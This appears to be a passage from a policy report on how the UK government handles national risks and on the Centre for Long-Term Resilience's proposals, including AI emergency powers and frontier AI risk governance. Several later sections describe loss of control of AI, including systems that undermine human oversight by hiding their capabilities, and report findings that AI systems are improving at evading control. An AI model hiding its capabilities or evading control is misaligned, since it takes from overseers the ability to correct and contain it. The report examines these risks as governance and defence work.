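|---|---|---|---|
| Look 15 to 25 years ahead | Work on chronic risks under way | First public analysis of chronic risks | Acute risks still assessed over two or five years |
| Assess vulnerability to acute risks | Internal check of response capabilities | Tool for locating vulnerable people | Matrix still plots likelihood against impact |
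| Assess linked risks together | Stated as an aim | Promise to study how risks interact | Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones |
| Name an owner and deadline for each mitigation | Revised list of lead departments | Lead departments kept | New guidance for lead departments due in autumn |

The UK Government acted most fully on the request for a longer view, and it plans another edition of its chronic risks analysis before the end of this Parliament. But an extreme risk can also be acute, as CLTR pointed out in March 2023. A sudden engineered pandemic in 2040 would fall outside the register's five-year horizon, and it would not fit naturally in an analysis of slow, continuous pressures either.

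Officials use the word "vulnerability" in a different sense from CLTR. Their Risk Vulnerability Tool estimates how many people a given emergency would hit especially hard, such as those who are old, ill or poor. This is useful for planning, but it does not measure how exposed the country is to one risk compared with another. The National Capabilities Assessment comes closer to what CLTR wanted, since officials use it to test the government's preparedness against its worst-case scenarios. They organise it by capability, such as managing large numbers of casualties, rather than by risk, which makes sense when the same hospitals and stockpiles would serve in many emergencies. The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot use it to see which risks the country has neglected.

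Most progress on linked risks is still to come. The 2026 register lists eight "linked scenarios", but these appear to be variants of a single risk, such as coastal, river and surface flooding, rather than several disasters at once. According to the Cabinet Office, a digital platform that helps officials see the effects of simultaneous risks was due to get its first users in July 2026. The government is also reviewing the assessment method so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes from 2027.

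### How much was CLTR's doing

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was pleased with the framework's first year. Its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023) said that a number of the government's commitments "largely reflect our recommendations". It listed the restarted exercises, a programme to clarify who owns catastrophic risks, expert advice on the national assessment, a public survey and more international work.

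That shows that CLTR and the government agreed, but not that CLTR influenced the government. The government promised the exercises and the clearer ownership in the Framework itself, before CLTR responded to it. The shift to five-year horizons and the removal of chronic risks also came earlier, in an assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022.

A review by the Royal Academy of Engineering is also a strong rival explanation. The Cabinet Office commissioned this review of its method in January 2021, five months before CLTR's first report and more than a year before Ginns arrived. The reviewers studied 17 examples of how industry and government handle risk, from Shell's long-range scenarios to the electricity operator's forecasts. *Building resilience*, the academy's report, recommends paying more attention to impact and preparedness and less to likelihood, exploring how risks depend on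 each other, considering several scenarios, and reviewing each risk when needed instead of on a fixed cycle. CLTR asked for very similar changes in 2022 and 2023. The academy reports that officials adopted many of its recommendations in the 2021/22 assessment, and the 2023 register credits the academy's work along with the House of Lords inquiry.

CLTR may have had some influence through that inquiry, since Ord and Nelson both gave evidence to it. Ginns was supposed to spend much of his time on private meetings and advice notes, which would leave little public record. CLTR's best claim to direct influence is perhaps the government's survey of public risk perception. CLTR suggested a survey in its August 2023 response to the register, and the government announced one in December, but officials may already have been planning it. The government said results would come in 2024 but only questioned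 people in March and April 2025, when over 10,000 adults took part in the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2025).

On the public evidence, CLTR probably strengthened the case for reforms others had begun. The government has been slowest to adopt the CLTR requests that went beyond the academy's main principles, such as a fixed horizon of 15 to 25 years and a deadline for every mitigation.

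### National security and the public

In its March 2023 response, CLTR warned that ministers might see resilience through a "national security lens" and lose sight of other risks. The government had just presented "security through resilience" as a new model, and the Commons debate that followed was mostly about Ukraine, hostile states and defence spending. Ginns had reason to worry, because a country that thinks mainly about enemies may neglect accidents, diseases and storms, which cannot be deterred.

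The warning has proved partly right. By 2026 the Security Minister was presenting the government's progress on resilience. The government's new commitments included a Home Defence Programme and updated "War Books", plans for how departments would act in a conflict. In a parliamentary debate that June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience*, one speaker complained that the minister's brief did not cover "anywhere near the full range of threats". The register has stayed broader. In the 2026 edition, officials raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the maximum and added entries for a major digital failure and disruption to the criminal justice system.

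In a New Statesman article, *How to turn the UK into “resilient Britain”*, Ginns (2024) praised the way Whitehall reorganised itself before the Second World War by bringing in experts and new technology. He wanted the civil service to recruit more scientists and engineers and to stop moving generalists on before they had learned a subject. He also argued that government could not build resilience alone. He pointed to Finland, where a specialist organisation works with businesses to maintain critical supplies, and to Sweden's new civic duty for people trained in emergency services and electricity provision.

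For Britain he proposed a national cadre of civil reservists, with training in emergency response and cyber defence for young people, and a local resilience forum in every constituency to bring community groups together. He also wanted citizens to feel a stronger duty to help the country prepare. He thought the cadre would not cost much, but gave no figure. The forums would be a large undertaking, since Britain has 650 constituencies and England has only 38 existing Local Resilience Forums. Giving hundreds of volunteer groups the same name as these bodies would risk confusion in an emergency, though neighbours could still be organised before a crisis under another name.

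The government has since moved towards involving the public, but more cautiously. The 2023 register was explicitly not for a general audience. By 2025 ministers were advising people to keep bottled water and a torch at home, and they planned to launch a campaign on household preparation later in 2026, lasting several years and including material for schools. They have also set aside up to £2.5 million to support civil society groups in England until March 2029. The 2026 progress report does not include the kind of civil reserve Ginns proposed. Ministers also consulted on a stronger legal duty for emergency services and councils to work with voluntary groups, but in December 2025 they decided to analyse the responses further and consider options that don't require legislation.

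## AI as a national risk

In 2021 CLTR singled out AI and biology as extreme risks that policymakers neglected compared with nuclear war and climate change. Three researchers contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*: Jess Whittlestone, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Jade Leung, who advised on policy at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board.

Ord and colleagues sorted the dangers of existing AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is using AI to do harm, for example by making fake videos to disrupt politics. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural risks develop more slowly as more people and firms use AI, which could entrench existing discrimination, put many people out of work quickly, or concentrate power in a few companies and states. They treated human-level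 AI separately, as an extreme risk if its goals did not match human ones, and cited a survey in which scientists' median estimate for its arrival was 2040.

The chapter contained five requests and gave costs for three. One was for the government to spend £600,000 a year measuring progress in AI and its effects on society. Another was to spend £1.5 million bringing technical experts into Parliament and the civil service. The third was to spend £200,000 testing computer and AI systems throughout their working lives, partly by having friendly hackers attack them. At the staff costs Ord had assumed for his risk units, £200,000 would pay for two or three people, which seems very few for the number of systems involved.

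The other two requests concerned defence. CLTR wanted Britain to promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and to persuade other countries to do the same, because automation makes an accidental launch more likely. It also wanted the Ministry of Defence to change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry called a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard so close to human intelligence that no system then in development could meet it. Under that definition, the ministry could build highly automated weapons and still say it had no autonomous ones.

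All five requests were about the government's own conduct. None would have placed a duty on an AI company, and none dealt directly with an AI system escaping human control, although the report elsewhere recommended more safety research. CLTR later took up both company duties and loss of control.

### Acute, chronic or an amplifier

The first complaint the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) made about the 2023 register was that it did not list AI among the acute risks. CLTR acknowledged that officials saw AI as both an acute and a chronic risk, but wanted them to cover its sudden effects as well, since AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. It welcomed the government's plan for a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the team that autumn.

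*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers from CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, also shows how difficult AI is to classify. It arranged risks by stage in the life of an AI system. According to CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), the guide warned that a system built for business may tolerate more errors than a public body can accept in important decisions, and that the combined effect of many errors over time is hard to measure. Thousands of small errors in benefit decisions, for instance, might do great harm without causing an emergency, whereas a cyberattack that uses AI could cause one overnight.

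If officials treat AI as an acute risk, they need a specific event, a reasonable worst-case scenario, scores for likelihood and impact, and a lead department with a plan to respond. If they treat it as chronic, they describe the current situation and several possible futures, without a score. If they treat it as an amplifier, the owner of every other risk must assess how AI affects it, and AI has no scenario or score of its own.

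The amplifier approach leaves the analysis to people who know each risk, but it can hide the total increase in risk. Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 2 per cent chance of happening, and AI raises each chance to 3 per cent. Every department could correctly report an unchanged likelihood score of three, because that score covers everything from 1 to 5 per cent. Yet the chance that at least one of the disasters happens would rise from about 18 per cent to 26 per cent.

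The government now combines the chronic and amplifier approaches. The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" as one of its 26 risks. It has separate entries for disinformation, the dominance of global technology companies, cyber threats and engineering biology, which cover several of the dangers that CLTR grouped under AI. Officials mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. They also suggested an exercise for businesses in which AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms cannot find enough people to defend their networks.

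In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government again gives AI as an example of a chronic risk and explains that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Risk owners must now show how AI affects their acute risks, which partly meets CLTR's request.

Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the register. The guide describes cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, disruption to data infrastructure, digital resilience failure, interference in democracy, disruption to criminal justice, and accidental damage to the gas network. AI could contribute to most of these, but none is specifically about an AI system.

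### Whether AI should have its own entry

There is a reasonable case against a single entry for AI. The register lists events, whereas AI is a technology that could contribute to dozens of them. One scenario cannot represent both a flood of fake videos before an election and a faulty program that shuts down a power station, and one score for both would be useless to a planner. The UK Government similarly argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes assessments based on probability less effective.

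The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm or an AI system has cut off its electricity. And if one department were responsible for AI risk, others might stop thinking about it. Ministers had much the same worry about a chief risk officer.

However, CLTR's 2023 response asked officials to cover AI's sudden effects, and it did not ask for a single entry. Officials could use several scenarios, each with its own lead department, as they already do for cyberattacks. Uncertainty is not a decisive objection either, since the 2026 register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years. Officials can base that estimate on past pandemics, but they have no comparable record for an AI system that people can no longer control. A score for that risk might be little better than a guess, but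 officials could describe a scenario without publishing a score, as they did in 2023 for attacks on the UK.

The argument about common consequences is also incomplete. Generators and stockpiles limit the damage from an AI system attacking hospitals, but somebody still has to stop the system. Often only the company that runs it could do so quickly, so the government would need a way to make that company act.

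### Emergency powers

Tommy Shaffer Shane, CLTR's director of AI policy, addressed this problem in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025 to coincide with the Labour Party's conference. He made 34 proposals for the AI bill that ministers had promised. He told TIME that without new powers, the government would be "scrambling to find levers" in a crisis, and that some of them might not work.

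*Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the report's four objectives. The government should get information about threats from the most advanced AI. The government and companies should manage the threats they already know about, and the two should regularly practise their response together. In an emergency, the government should be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR modelled this framework on Britain's approach to biological security and wanted a published AI Security Strategy to match the biological one.

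Companies would also have to report serious security incidents. CLTR had asked for broader incident reporting in 2024. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* describes CLTR's concern that DSIT might not see failures in public services, discrimination by AI models, or harm from AI companions and therapists. The narrower 2025 request is easier to justify as an emergency measure, but it would miss much of the slow harm that makes AI a chronic risk.

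Shaffer Shane accepted that governments would probably not stop companies from releasing dangerous models, and that "more dangerous models" would be "more widely deployed than you would ideally want". He planned to prepare for the results. This may be realistic for a country with few of the leading AI companies, but it limits what the powers could achieve. Ministers could block a hosted model in Britain but could not make an American company shut it down elsewhere. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with a copy can keep running it, so only action before release would help.

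Ministers have not introduced the kind of bill CLTR wanted. According to the House of Lords Library, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had published no such legislation by January 2026. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs in December 2025 that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one comprehensive bill. A short law on emergency powers would fit that description fairly well, though she was not replying to CLTR.

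### Who is responsible for loss of control

In February 2026 CLTR released two publications on loss of control of AI, a danger for which its 2021 chapter had offered no direct remedy. Both are listed in a copy of its AI page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*. The first, on 2 February, described a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for detecting and analysing worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world. *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* followed a day later.

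The House of Lords Library describes two kinds of loss of control over AI. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complicated, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate. In the active kind, an AI system undermines human control, perhaps by hiding what it can do. Someone might design it to do this, or its developers might accidentally give it goals that conflict with theirs.

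This distinction makes classification even harder. Passive loss of control looks like a chronic risk, since an organisation could hand over decisions to AI for years without a clear moment of failure. Active loss of control could be an acute risk, where someone has to contain an incident within hours. A long passive phase might also make an active incident more damaging, because fewer people would know how to operate without the AI system.

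The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to report on preparing for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on how to define and detect a loss of control. The government's AI Security Institute studies ways to keep AI systems under control and funds research on aligning them with human intentions. In December 2025 the institute reported that AI systems had improved in some of the abilities they would need to evade control. Experts disagree about whether and when active loss of control will become a significant risk.

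On 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after CLTR's report, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered five days later that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT's own AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the exchange. Jarvis did not promise to add the scenarios to the national register, and the seven new risks that appeared in July did not include them. In March another minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress" in AI, according to Parallel Parliament.

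Jarvis was answering an MP, not CLTR, but the answer shows where the government records the risk. DSIT is a sensible department to study the risk because it works closely with the AI Security Institute. Jarvis did not address the harder questions of how likely DSIT considered the scenarios, who would lead the response to one, or what local emergency planners should do. An entry in the national register would not settle all of these questions, but it would give planners outside Whitehall a scenario to work from.

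### The three lines model in AI companies

James Ginns also helped to apply the three lines model to companies that develop advanced AI. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) had already suggested how AI companies could adopt the model.

In *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* (2024), Ben Robinson and Ginns proposed that AI companies manage risk through three lines. The first would be the teams that build and release models, the second a risk officer with supporting staff, and the third internal auditors who report to the board. According to an AI-written summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, they found that companies managed risk in an ad hoc and fragmented way and wanted the law to require better practice.

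A legal requirement matters because an AI company's board has different interests from the public. In CLTR's plan for government, the third line would answer to Parliament, which represents the people at risk. A company's auditors answer to directors, who might reasonably accept a small chance of a disaster if most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Three lines can help directors learn of a risk, but cannot by themselves make directors care enough about it.

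Ginns and colleagues returned to the subject in February 2025. In December, his co-author Malcolm Murray helped to score 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The team used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18 per cent overall, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34 per cent.

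The scores for risk governance, the part closest to CLTR's proposals, were similarly low, with a median of 20 per cent:

| Company | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| Nvidia | 23% |
| Amazon | 21% |
| Naver | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |

Companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50 per cent. They did much worse on oversight of those decisions. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit. A company that copied the best governance commitment from each of its rivals would score 75 per cent, so most of the missing measures already exist somewhere in the industry. OpenAI has a strong advisory group on safety, for example, and G42, an AI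 company from Abu Dhabi, has a dedicated risk committee.

Anthropic came closest to having a chief risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's safety policy but also approves decisions to train and release models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first line of defence, which manages risk, or the second, which oversees how it is managed. The Cabinet Office has a similar problem when it helps to write the plans it is supposed to oversee.

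These results support CLTR's diagnosis, but they are not fully independent evidence for it. The study shares an author with CLTR's work. It also took its criteria from the same tradition of risk management, so a company that controlled risk well by other means could score badly. The researchers assessed written commitments rather than what companies did. A firm could therefore score well while ignoring its own policy, and would score zero for good auditors it never mentioned. Still, outsiders have little other evidence to use. California can fine large developers for breaking their published frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to provide a framework.

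The companies' plans for reducing risk were weakest on protection against loss of control, with a median score of 6 per cent. Most companies described planned research instead of measures they had ready. If one of DSIT's loss-of-control scenarios came true soon, new emergency powers might let ministers order a company to regain control of its system, but the company might not know how.
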